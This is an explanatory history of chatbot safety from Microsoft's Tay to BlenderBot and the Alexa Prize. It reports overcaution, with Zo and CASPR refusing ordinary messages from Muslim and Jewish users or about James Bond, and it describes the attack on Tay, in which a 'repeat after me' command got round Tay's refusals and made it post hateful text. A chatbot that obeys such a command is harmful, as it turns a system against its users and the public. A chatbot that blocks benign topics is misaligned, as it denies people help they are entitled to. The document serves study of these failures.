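# Safety of open-domain chatbots from Tay to BlenderBot, 2016–2021

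## Open-domain chatbots and how their safety was measured

An open-domain chatbot is a program meant to converse on any subject, without a fixed task. Researchers also call such programs social bots or chit-chat models. A task assistant, by contrast, books a flight or reserves a table, and anyone can check afterwards whether the booking exists. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes such assistants as programs that respond to keywords or intents (the job the user wants done) and typically answer anything else with a generic apology. An open-domain chatbot has to produce some reply even when a user brings up religion, an illness or a hatred of the neighbours.

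Between 2016 and 2021, technology companies increasingly built open-domain chatbots by training neural networks on people's online conversations. The chatbots became fluent, but some also insulted people, agreed with hateful remarks or gave dangerous advice. The best-known early case is Tay, which Microsoft withdrew in March 2016, less than a day after its launch. Researchers responded by developing detectors for unsafe messages, creating new training data and changing the chatbots themselves. Judging those methods requires knowing how a chatbot produces its replies and which replies the researchers counted as unsafe.

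### How a chatbot chooses a reply

The oldest way to build a chatbot is with hand-written rules. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, looked for patterns in the user's sentence and substituted a few words, so its replies were versions of what the user had just typed. Kuki, a five-time winner of the Loebner Prize for human-like chatbots, still ran largely on scripted patterns in 2021. Rules let their author control the wording, though not completely. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) tested Kuki on offensive messages. The replies that all their detection tools flagged often repeated part or all of the user's words.

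A retrieval system picks its reply from a large set of sentences that people have already written, usually every reply in its training data. It scores how well each candidate fits the conversation so far and outputs the one with the highest score. This worked well for small models. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) compared a retrieval model with a small model that composed its own replies, and judges preferred the retrieval model's conversations by 67% to 33%. A developer can in principle read through all the candidates and delete the bad ones, although a sentence that is harmless on its own may still be harmful as a reply in some conversations.

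An end-to-end model composes its reply piece by piece. It is a neural network trained to map the conversation so far directly to a reply, without hand-written rules in between. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the program chooses one, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole reply *T*, made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, after a conversation *S* is the product of these steps:

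$$p(T \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid S,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to maximize this product for the replies people gave. Nobody can read all the possible replies beforehand, because there is no list of them.

In 2019 it was still unclear whether a single network could replace older chatbots, many of which combined rules, retrieval and a separate dialogue manager. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained Microsoft's DialoGPT on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit (*DialoGPT*, 2019), and its replies came close to human ones in single-turn tests. Google's Meena followed in January 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversation, and judges rated its replies sensible and specific more often than those of the older chatbots it was compared with.

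### The training of BlenderBot

Facebook released its first BlenderBot in April 2020, and most of the company's later safety experiments started from it. Its training had two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learned to predict a Reddit comment from the preceding thread, using 1.5 billion examples. Roller and colleagues filtered the comments with simple rules, none of them specifically for abuse. They dropped comments by known bots, comments containing web links, very short and very long comments, and comments that someone had already removed or deleted.

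The second stage, fine-tuning, continued the training on far smaller sets of conversations by crowdworkers, people paid online by the task. There were four of these sets:

- ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances), in which two strangers get to know each other while each plays an invented character, was there for personality.
- Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens, was there for empathy.
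- Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000), in which the partners discuss a topic in depth with the help of Wikipedia passages, was there for knowledge.
- Blended Skill Talk (76,000) mixes the three skills within one conversation.

Together, the sets contain about 460,000 utterances, fewer than one for every 3,000 Reddit examples. The utterances were polite because the crowdworkers were told not to use toxic or biased language. BST 2.7B, the version with 2.7 billion parameters, is named after the initials of the fourth set.

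Crowdworkers preferred the best BlenderBot to Meena 75% to 25% when asked which they would rather talk to for a long conversation. Researchers call this appeal engagingness, and measuring it became the standard way to check whether a safety measure had made a chatbot worse. The training method was not used for long. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) notes that general language models such as GPT-3, which learn from all kinds of text, had also proved useful as a starting point for dialogue.

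### Why imitation brings abuse with it

The training objective rewards the network for predicting what a person wrote next, even if it was an insult, and has no term for harm. Roller and colleagues measured the effect on their smallest model, which has 90 million parameters. They had it reply to openings from Reddit and ConvAI2, then ran its replies and those that people had given through a safety classifier, a model that labels a message as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of replies flagged as unsafe.

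| Source of the reply | Reddit openings | ConvAI2 openings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Model after Reddit pre-training only | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 9.5% | 1.6% |

On Reddit, the pre-trained model was about as rude as Reddit's users. In polite conversation (second column), it produced flagged replies three times as often as people did, so it had carried over rudeness from its training data. Fine-tuning on a comparatively tiny amount of civil conversation removed most of this rudeness.

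A larger network made little difference. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, repeated the comparison using a model with 2.7 billion parameters, thirty times as many. Fine-tuning reduced the flagged share from 19.3% to 10.0% on Reddit openings and from 8.1% to 1.8% on ConvAI2.

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft removed some of the abuse from DialoGPT's training data, using a large blocklist of offensive phrases and excluding whole Reddit communities. They still warned that the model could give offence and tended to agree with unethical or biased statements. Roller and colleagues doubted that filtering could ever be enough, because these models tend to copy from the conversation, so an abusive user supplies the abuse that the training data lacked. Xu and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison in which people used profanity almost thirty times as often with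 the chatbot Cleverbot as with another human.

### Scoring a safety classifier

Every figure in the table above depends on a classifier, and a classifier's error rate depends first on the examples it learned from. Facebook's classifiers began with the Wikipedia Toxic Comments dataset, which came from a study of quarrels among Wikipedia's editors. In that study, *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) drew 115,737 comments from a set of 63 million on the site's discussion pages and had at least ten crowdworkers judge each one for personal attacks. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, which was too few to train on, so the researchers added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of these, 16.9% were attacks, which raised the share in the whole collection to 11.7%.

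A later version, made for a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, sorts comments into seven classes: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate and non-toxic. Chatbot researchers merged the first six into a single offensive class. Accuracy, the share of comments a classifier labels correctly, is a poor measure here because about 90% of the comments are safe. A classifier that labels every comment safe would be about 90% accurate without detecting any offensive comments.

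Researchers therefore used precision and recall. Let TP be the number of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, FP the number of safe messages that it flags by mistake, and FN the number of unsafe messages that it misses. Then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

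Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier catches. Unsafe F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so the program that labels everything safe scores zero. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019), the first classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments had a precision of 85.29% and a recall of 81.53%, which gives an unsafe F1 of 83.37%.

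Some earlier work had instead reported weighted F1, which averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes in proportion to their size. On the Wikipedia data, this average hides most of the difference in how well classifiers detect unsafe text. A simple classifier that averages word vectors reached a weighted F1 of 94.8%, and a much more powerful network reached 96.7%, but their unsafe F1 scores were 71.4% and 83.4%.

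Unsafe F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common unsafe messages are in the test. The researchers in effect set the 10% share of unsafe messages in the Wikipedia data when they added the blocked users. If the classifier with 85% precision kept the same rates of hits and false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia comments, where fewer than one in a hundred is an attack, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

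In 2021, Dinan and colleagues ran three common tools on 500 messages from conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots, and showed how far the tools' results could differ. The tools were a list of offensive words, a safety classifier from the 2019 work, and Perspective API, an online service that scores the toxicity of a text.

| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsafe F1 |
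|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 59.4% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 12.9% |
| Safety classifier | 69.0% | 70.4% | 49.3% | 58.0% |
| Perspective API | 68.4% | 82.4% | 34.6% | 48.7% |

The percentages imply that 217 of the 500 messages were unsafe and that the word list caught 15 of them, with one false alarm. The ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 50%. The harmonic mean is used instead because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Dinan and colleagues advise choosing high recall to keep a chatbot's own output clean, and high precision where a false alarm would mean accusing a user of abuse. The best recall on these messages, which were far harder to classify than Wikipedia comments, was below one half.

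These errors carry over to the scores that the classifiers give chatbots, so the flagged shares for BlenderBot are more trustworthy as comparisons between models than as estimates of how often a model gives offence. The method fails for a chatbot with a built-in classifier because, as Xu and colleagues point out, such a system looks perfect if the same classifier grades it. They used human judges for those cases. They also measured engagingness, because a chatbot that answers every message by saying it does not know how to respond will offend hardly anyone but is useless.

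### What counted as offensive

In 2019, Dinan and colleagues told crowdworkers that a message was offensive if it was not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They chose this wording to cover several kinds of unacceptable content without imposing their own definition of each. The reference to someone just met online was meant to reflect the setting of a public forum.

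The standard covers more than hate speech and insults. In the 2021 tests, the classifier flagged a BlenderBot reply in which the chatbot said it was more of a whiskey drinker than a wine drinker. Dinan and colleagues guessed that the trigger was talk of alcohol with a stranger who might be underage. The standard also differs from that of the original Wikipedia labels, which recorded whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, so a classifier trained on both collections learns from labels based on two different standards.

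Context can change whether a message is safe. "Yes, you should" is harmless on its own but harmful as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. The Wikipedia labels apply to single comments, so a classifier trained only on them has no such cases in its training data.

Judges also disagree about the same words in the same context. Wulczyn and colleagues measured agreement among their crowdworkers at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This was similar to the agreement in other studies of online abuse. They argued that a comment may have no single true label. When they trained classifiers on the fraction of people who saw an attack (0.7 for seven out of ten) instead of the majority's label, the classifiers got better even at predicting the majority's label. Facebook's chatbot researchers nevertheless kept to two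 classes, safe and unsafe, which are easier to act on but don't distinguish a remark that offends everyone from one that offends six people in ten.

Cultural differences add to the disagreement. Dinan and colleagues in 2021 gave the example of politeness. Japanese speakers must consider social rank, while in Arabic-speaking cultures the equivalent of an English "please" can sound awkward or even rude between close friends. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States. They also accepted test examples only where several judges agreed, which they conceded could miss offence to minority groups.

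## Microsoft's Tay, March 2016, and the lessons drawn from it

### From launch to apology

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its research division and Bing search team had built the chatbot to talk like a 19-year-old American and aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the engineers had trained Tay on anonymized public data and material by professional comedians, and they expected it to learn more language from its users. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quotes the company's promise that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

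Microsoft modeled Tay on XiaoIce, a chatbot it had released in China in 2014. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that some 40 million people used XiaoIce, and that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether such a chatbot would appeal in a very different culture. XiaoIce's good record gave little indication of how Tay would fare on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have silenced anyone who tried to provoke it.

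People began provoking Tay on the day it launched. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by the social scientist Russell Thomas, reconstructed the events from public posts. At 11:00, a thread about Tay appeared on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for organized mischief. For almost six hours its users baited the chatbot more or less at random, and by Thomas's account they did it little harm. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Instructions appeared on 4chan five minutes later.

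Tay went on to deny the Holocaust, call for genocide and abuse feminists. Because its tweets were public, people could also use it to attack others. One user prompted it to insult Zoë Quinn, a game developer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets and took Tay offline about 16 hours after launch. By then it had posted more than 95,000 times.

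The company's explanation changed over the next two days. One statement on Thursday attributed the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning. Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) reported another that blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On Friday, Lee apologized and wrote that a coordinated attack had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He took full responsibility for failing to foresee it and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

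Tay came back five days later. Microsoft said that it had put the chatbot online by mistake during testing. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that the account got stuck in a loop, messaging itself several times a second to take a rest, in front of more than 200,000 followers.

### The repetition command and the question of learning

Tay's best-documented fault is the "repeat after me" command, which made it repeat a user's words. A reporter for The Verge, whose article the AI Incident Database preserves, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied from users in this way. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows how the command bypassed Tay's other defences. When a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark from Tay, it replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then started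 the "repeat after me" game and got the remark. Another built-in game, in which Tay circled and captioned a face in a photograph, also worked with a picture of Hitler.

Tay therefore had some filtering, although some critics at the time assumed it had none. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had some filters for vulgarity. After tweeting in favour of Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn, Tay also began to give nearly identical replies condemning it. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) took these replies as a sign that staff had intervened. Thomas thought a hand-written rule had produced them.

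It is much less certain that Tay learned its abuse from the people who attacked it. BuzzFeed News and IEEE Spectrum both state that it picked up hateful language and then produced it unprompted. Thomas at first wrote the same, but withdrew the claim after he searched for a case of Tay reusing dictated text and found none. His search is weak evidence too, since Microsoft had deleted many of the tweets and he had no access to Tay's code or logs.

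Both sides relied on the same tweet. Someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum presents this as language Tay picked up from its attackers. Thomas thought it a typical error of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, which had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and put them in the wrong place. The tweet fits either account. On launch day, Tay also sent an MIT Technology Review reporter a crude sexual remark about a singer, with little provocation. Such replies show that the repetition command was not the only problem, but they could have come from the original training data as easily as from that day's users.

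The command's origin is also a matter of inference. Thomas guessed that developers wrote it as a rule for their own tests and forgot to remove it. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* also reports his more specific theory that it came with ALICE, an open-source collection of chatbot rules. Microsoft never described the vulnerability in detail, so neither theory has been confirmed or ruled out.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen the attack

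Lee defended Microsoft in his apology, writing that it had built "a lot of filtering" into Tay, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. He argued that progress in AI required trying systems out with many people, often in public.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) rejected this in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. Their argument concerns learning software, their term for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Ordinary software is fixed at release. When a user finds an error, somebody at the company understands the code well enough to trace and repair it, so the company can reasonably let the public help with testing. Learning software keeps changing after release, and a neural network is hard to interpret even for the people who built it, so its developers cannot be confident of how it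 will behave. Because they know this in advance, they should expect unanticipated behaviour and guard against it before release. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had argued as early as 2008 that ignorance of what such a program will do is itself an ethical lapse. In their view, taking Tay down quickly was no excuse, because it was a reaction to harm already done. They also found it unclear whether Microsoft had reacted to the tweets or to the public outcry.

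They set out four duties for developers of learning software:

- The program should do its early learning in a controlled setting, from volunteers and regulated input.
- Law should protect the public, with something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people.
- Developers should be open about what they do not know about their system.
- Testing and filtering should go well beyond what is usual for other software, with more time before release.

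They also wanted people to monitor Tay for at least the first 24 hours. If staff had approved each tweet before it appeared, the public would have seen none of the abuse, and the attackers could not have told whether their efforts were working. This would have been expensive but feasible. Tay posted 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute, so some 17 people working without a break could have read them all at ten seconds a tweet. Microsoft could also have admitted fewer users. According to Ingram, the AI expert Azeem Azhar made a similar suggestion the day after the launch and added that a list of banned terms would not have been hard to make.

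The weak point in Miller and colleagues' argument is its diagnosis. If the repetition command was a fixed rule, a program that could not learn would have posted the worst tweets too. That makes Microsoft's position worse, because ordinary testing can find a command that lets strangers dictate a company's tweets. There was also a recent precedent. Ingram recalls that in 2015 Coca-Cola launched a bot that reposted messages from fans, and the media company Gawker got it to post passages from *Mein Kampf*.

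Several of the available precautions did not require a list of every possible misuse, which Lee was right to say nobody can write beforehand. Human approval, for example, works against attacks that nobody has thought of. The chatbot company Pandorabots used it for Mitsuku, later renamed Kuki. Pandorabots' chief executive told Quartz that Mitsuku could remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything it would retain for all users. She said people from 4chan had organized several attempts to corrupt Mitsuku and had failed.

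Developers also do not need to make mistakes in public to learn from them. Lee wrote that the stress tests had aimed to make talking to Tay "a positive experience", which suggests that the testers were cooperative. Developers can also tell testers to attack a chatbot, as Facebook's researchers did from 2019. Microsoft's defence is still right that a few dozen testers will not think of everything that thousands of strangers will try. This is a good reason to release a chatbot gradually, but Microsoft released Tay to all of Twitter at once.

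### Zo and the avoidance of topics

Microsoft released Tay's English-language successor, Zo, in December 2016 and kept it running until 2019. Zo also imitated a teenage girl, but it avoided politics and religion. When a message contained a sensitive word, Zo changed the subject or refused to discuss the topic, and it ended the conversation if the user persisted.

Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, published in July 2018, reported on more than a year of conversations with Zo. The journalist, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, sent Zo pairs of messages that differed mainly in a sensitive word. Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and a question about what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also dismissed a message saying that a song had played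 at her bar mitzvah, but responded to a mention of church on Sunday with ordinary small talk. The words that triggered Zo's refusals corresponded closely to the subjects that Tay's attackers had used. The filter was meant to stop anti-Muslim and antisemitic abuse, but it also turned away Muslim and Jewish users, including teenagers who might be looking for comfort. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation. After the enquiry, Zo reacted less harshly to a few of the words, but most of its behaviour did not change.

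Zo also failed to avoid some sensitive topics. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a reporter, who had asked about healthcare. A filter that looks for sensitive words in the user's message cannot catch this, because the question contained none. Zo also offered an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden when the reporter sent only bin Laden's name. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had acted to eliminate them. These anecdotes show that Zo's filtering both blocked harmless messages and let offensive replies through, but not how often it did either.

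*Let's Talk About Race*, by Schlesinger, O'Hara (of Microsoft Research) and Taylor (2018), explained why lists of banned words tend to fail in this way. After Tay, many developers of Twitter bots were astonished that Microsoft seemed not to have used such a list, which they regarded as the standard safeguard. One publicly available filter discards any tweet that contains a banned string of letters, even inside a longer word. Its developer accepted that this would block "homogenous" and "Pakistan", because the alternative was to let some slurs through. Schlesinger and colleagues argued that blocking "Pakistan" made an entire country and its diaspora invisible. They also argued that racist talk is only a small part of talk about race, and that deleting words removes the rest along with it while leaving racism that uses no banned word.

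Their own conversation with Zo illustrates the second problem. When they asked what Zo thought of A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, it answered with the name of an unrelated Indigenous people from the southeastern United States. The reply contained no offensive words and was offensive only in context. They proposed training chatbots on varied conversations about race, properly paying the people who create those conversations, and linking several specialized chatbots so that one could pass a subject it handled badly to another. They did not build or test any of this, so the paper is stronger as a criticism of word lists than as evidence for a replacement.

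### A wider list of hazards

By late 2017 researchers had begun to treat Tay as one case of a general problem. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) listed six areas of concern: bias, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model go wrong), privacy, safety, reinforcement learning and the reproducibility of research. They attributed Tay's slurs to the content it had trained on. They worried about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out behaviour and adjusts to rewards, because a system that learns while in use may change after its developers have tested it.

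They ran small experiments on three of these hazards. For bias, they applied an automatic detector of hate speech and offensive language to four collections of conversations commonly used for training. They then trained two end-to-end models on the Twitter collection and checked the replies.

| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit, politics | 2.38% | 4.50% |
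| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Technical help with Ubuntu software | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Twitter-trained models, search for the likeliest reply | 0.01–0.06% | 0.21–0.48% |
| Twitter-trained models, random sampling | 0.47–0.65% | 3.60–4.06% |

With random sampling, where the program draws each word according to its probability, the models were about as offensive as Twitter's users. The same models were offensive far less often when the program searched for the most likely complete reply. Imitation of the data was therefore only part of the cause, and the way a developer chose replies from the model also mattered. The detector also made errors, such as labelling "killing a process", a routine phrase for stopping a program, as hate speech until the researchers corrected for it.

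Henderson and colleagues also found that reducing gender bias in word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, had little effect on the gendered words a language model produced. They trained one model on ordinary vectors and another on vectors that earlier researchers had altered to reduce the bias, then had both continue sentences that began with stereotypically male or female occupations. After male occupations, 75.5% of the gendered words were male with ordinary vectors and 74.4% with the altered ones. After female occupations, the male share fell from 71.5% to 69.6%.

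The experiment on adversarial examples used 20 sentences, with 1,000 versions of each that changed a single character, plus six paraphrases. A retrieval chatbot replied to these, and the experiment measured how similar in meaning its replies were to its reply to the original sentence, on a scale where 1 is identical. In a chatbot trained on film discussions, the misspelled inputs scored 0.93 for similarity to the original inputs, but the replies scored only 0.67 for similarity to the original replies. When one letter was dropped from the title of the film *Inside Out*, the chatbot went from calling it hilarious to saying it wasn't funny. The experiment measured instability rather than harm, but it implies that a chatbot that answers one wording safely may not answer a slightly different wording safely.

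The privacy experiment simulated a device that accidentally records a secret and later trains on it. The researchers added ten pairs of secret phrases to 10,000 exchanges about Ubuntu, just under 0.1% of the data. When the phrases were unlike the rest of the data, entering the first phrase of a pair made the trained model produce the second with nearly 100% accuracy. Secrets made of words from the ordinary exchanges were harder to extract. An attacker would have needed to know the exact first phrase, and the model and dataset were small, so the experiment showed that such leaks could happen but not how likely they were in a real product.

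Henderson and colleagues thought an absolute guarantee of safety probably impossible, because it would require a complete definition of safe conversation. They proposed a conditional one instead: train a model to predict unsafe replies, then put an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot produces a reply which that model considers unsafe. They gave no formula, but the classifier's recall *r* determines what such a limit is worth. Since the flagged replies include at least the unsafe ones that the classifier catches,

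$$P(\text{flagged}) \ge r \times P(\text{unsafe}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{unsafe}) \le \frac{P(\text{flagged})}{r}$$

A classifier with a recall of 49.3%, the best figure in the 2021 comparison of tools on provoked conversations, misses slightly more than half of the unsafe replies. If it flags 1% of all replies, up to about 2% could be unsafe. Blocking every flagged reply would reduce the limit "with respect to the model" to zero, but the unsafe replies that the classifier missed would still reach users.

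Both probabilities also depend on what users write. A limit measured on friendly conversations would not have held for Tay on the afternoon of 23 March, when users were looking for inputs its developers had not tried. A useful limit would need a classifier whose recall stays high when people try to defeat it.

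## Filtering and answering abuse in the Alexa Prize, 2016–2021

Six months after Microsoft withdrew Tay, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest for university teams that would again put experimental chatbots in front of the public. Teams had to build "socialbots" that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. They also had to stop their bots from saying offensive things and decide how the bots should reply to offensive remarks from users.

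### How the competition worked

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year of the competition from Amazon's side. A user said "Alexa, let's chat" to an Amazon speaker, heard a short notice about the competition, and then talked with one of 15 socialbots without learning which university had built it. Amazon's software converted the user's speech to text and the bot's text to speech, and the teams built the software that produced the bot's replies. Afterwards Alexa asked the user to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again.

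During an early feedback phase, Amazon sent more users to the bots with higher ratings. During the semifinals, it gave every bot equal traffic to make the comparison fair. Amazon also monitored the bots' replies, and if its system detected a profane or offensive one, it switched the bot off and notified the team. The team could put the bot back online after fixing the problem, but had to wait at least six hours.

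The Alexa Prize began more cautiously than Tay. Amazon's employees tried the socialbots first, and before the public launch on 8 May 2017 each team received a report on how its bot handled profanity and controversial remarks. An offensive reply also reached only one household, rather than being posted publicly on Twitter. However, the off switch worked only after somebody had heard the reply, and the audience was large. Users spent over 40,000 hours talking to the bots in 2017 and over 60,000 in 2018, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018).

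Much of the risk came from the text the teams' bots used. Many bots retrieved sentences from Reddit or Twitter, or learned from them, and a remark that was acceptable in its original thread could be appalling when a bot repeated it to someone at home. Reuters reported in December 2018 that one socialbot had told a user to kill their foster parents, quoting a Reddit post without its context. Another had described sexual intercourse using words that are harmless on their own, such as "deeper". Amazon said such cases were rare among millions of users.

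There is no good public figure for how rare these incidents were. Ram and colleagues wrote that incidents stayed infrequent in 2017 but gave no count. Amazon's first monitor looked for words on a list, so it would have missed the second case that Reuters described. Ram and colleagues also published an error rate, between 20.8% and 28.6% of replies during the semifinals, but it combines inappropriate replies with incorrect and irrelevant ones, which were probably far more common.

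### From word lists to a trained classifier

The first filter was a blocklist, which Amazon shared with the teams. Amazon also tried to train classifiers for profanity, sexual content, racially offensive content, other hate speech, insults and violence. These early classifiers relied on short sequences of words, so they worked better for categories with a distinctive vocabulary. The best profanity classifier was over 97% accurate and caught 90% of cases. The classifier for racially offensive replies was 96% accurate but caught only 70%, and the one for insults was 93% accurate but caught only 40%, since people can insult each other with ordinary words.

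Better classifiers needed more examples than anyone had labelled. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, got around the shortage by letting a word list and a small labelled dataset choose millions of training examples from Reddit. They used "sensitive" as a broad term for hateful, offensive, sexual or otherwise risky content. The method went as follows:

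1. They ranked more than 5,000 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums, by the share of words that appeared on a blocklist of about 800. In the crudest forum the share was 9.7%.
2. They treated the 144 forums above 1% as sensitive and the 2,802 forums below 0.2% as safe, and trained a first classifier on comments from the two groups.
3. They trained another classifier on the labelled Wikipedia comments.
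4. From the most sensitive forums, they took 7 million comments to which the Wikipedia classifier gave a probability above 0.8 of being sensitive, and 3 million that contained a blocklisted word. From the least sensitive forums they took 10 million comments with a probability below 0.3 and no blocklisted word.
5. They trained the final classifier on these comments, holding back a fifth of them for tuning and testing.

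Each classifier was a neural network that processes a message word by word in both directions. Khatri and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,929 messages from the 2017 competition, 1,517 of which people had labelled as sensitive. The precision and recall below are for sensitive messages. The fourth column gives the F1 calculated from them, and the last gives the F1 that Amazon published, which averages the scores for sensitive and safe messages.

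| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1, sensitive messages | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 99.4% | 24.6% | 39.4% | 63.0% |
| Trained on tweets | 49.2% | 65.3% | 56.1% | 74.9% |
| Trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% | 58.1% | 74.0% |
| Trained on Reddit, first classifier | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| Trained on Reddit, final classifier | 90.1% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 95.5% |

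The blocklist hardly ever raised a false alarm but missed three in four sensitive messages. Extending it did not solve the problem, because words such as "devil" and "ugly" also appear in innocent remarks. The classifier trained on tweets instead raised too many false alarms. Half of its flags were wrong, possibly because 83% of the messages in its training data were sensitive, compared with only a quarter of those it was tested on. The Wikipedia classifier was as precise as the blocklist but still missed most sensitive messages. Wikipedia comments were typically 23 words long, compared with four for messages to socialbots.

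The published averages slightly exaggerate the final classifier's quality, and also its lead over the Wikipedia classifier. The final classifier's 95.5% matches a weighted F1, but the Wikipedia classifier's 74.0% matches a plain average of the two classes, and weighting would raise it to about 82%. Recall still improved greatly, from 41% to 92%, and this gain does not depend on the averaging. On Wikipedia comments, the best Reddit-based version reached an average of 95.5%, which Facebook's researchers exceeded in 2019 with BERT, a newer type of network.

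The method works because it labels a comment partly by the comments it appears among, so the classifier learned that a sentence can be risky even if it contains no offensive words. It flagged the claim that Santa Claus is an elaborate lie, which a child might overhear, and a statement about the capital of Israel. Khatri and colleagues count such flags as successes, though a user who wants to discuss the Middle East might disagree. None of the classifiers caught a backhanded compliment on doing well "for someone with your education level". The classifiers also judged each message without its context.

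### The filters that teams built

Amazon put the classifier into the toolkit it gave the eight teams of 2018, and several used it. Others built their own filters. Khatri and colleagues report that the Eve team divided its blocklist into three groups: blatantly offensive words, words that often accompany offensive language, and words that might offend a particular user. The bot discussed words in the third group only with the user's permission.

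Tartan, Carnegie Mellon University's socialbot, filtered replies according to their source. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tartan* that scripted replies needed no filter because the team had written them. The bot checked retrieved replies for controversial content, and it was much stricter with social media than with established news outlets. Its classifier was trained on Reddit comments, with the site's "controversial" score as the label. The score required no paid annotators, but it measures whether a comment divided readers, not whether it was offensive, so a hateful remark could score low in a forum where everyone agreed with it.

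The Heriot-Watt University team in Edinburgh was more concerned with what users said. It labelled conversations from the competition by hand and trained its bot, Alana, to detect abuse and steer the conversation elsewhere. Stanford's team, by contrast, approved some content in advance. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), by Paranjape and colleagues, describes how the team gave its bot opinions by collecting 900,000 tweets in which people gave a reason for liking or disliking something. The team then approved by hand 1,012 reasons on 109 uncontroversial topics, such as animals and food. This method is very safe, but it limits an open-domain chatbot to a short list of opinions.

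By the fourth competition, the rules had become restrictive. In 2017, politics was one of five subjects Amazon wanted socialbots to discuss. Basu, Wang and colleagues (2021) write in *CASPR* that their bot had to filter out potentially sensitive remarks about politics, alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, psychology, religion, sex, society and violence. Their team at the University of Texas at Dallas compiled a long blocklist but found that it blocked far too much. Users became frustrated when CASPR refused to continue after they mentioned James Bond, which the bot filtered because a bond is a financial product.

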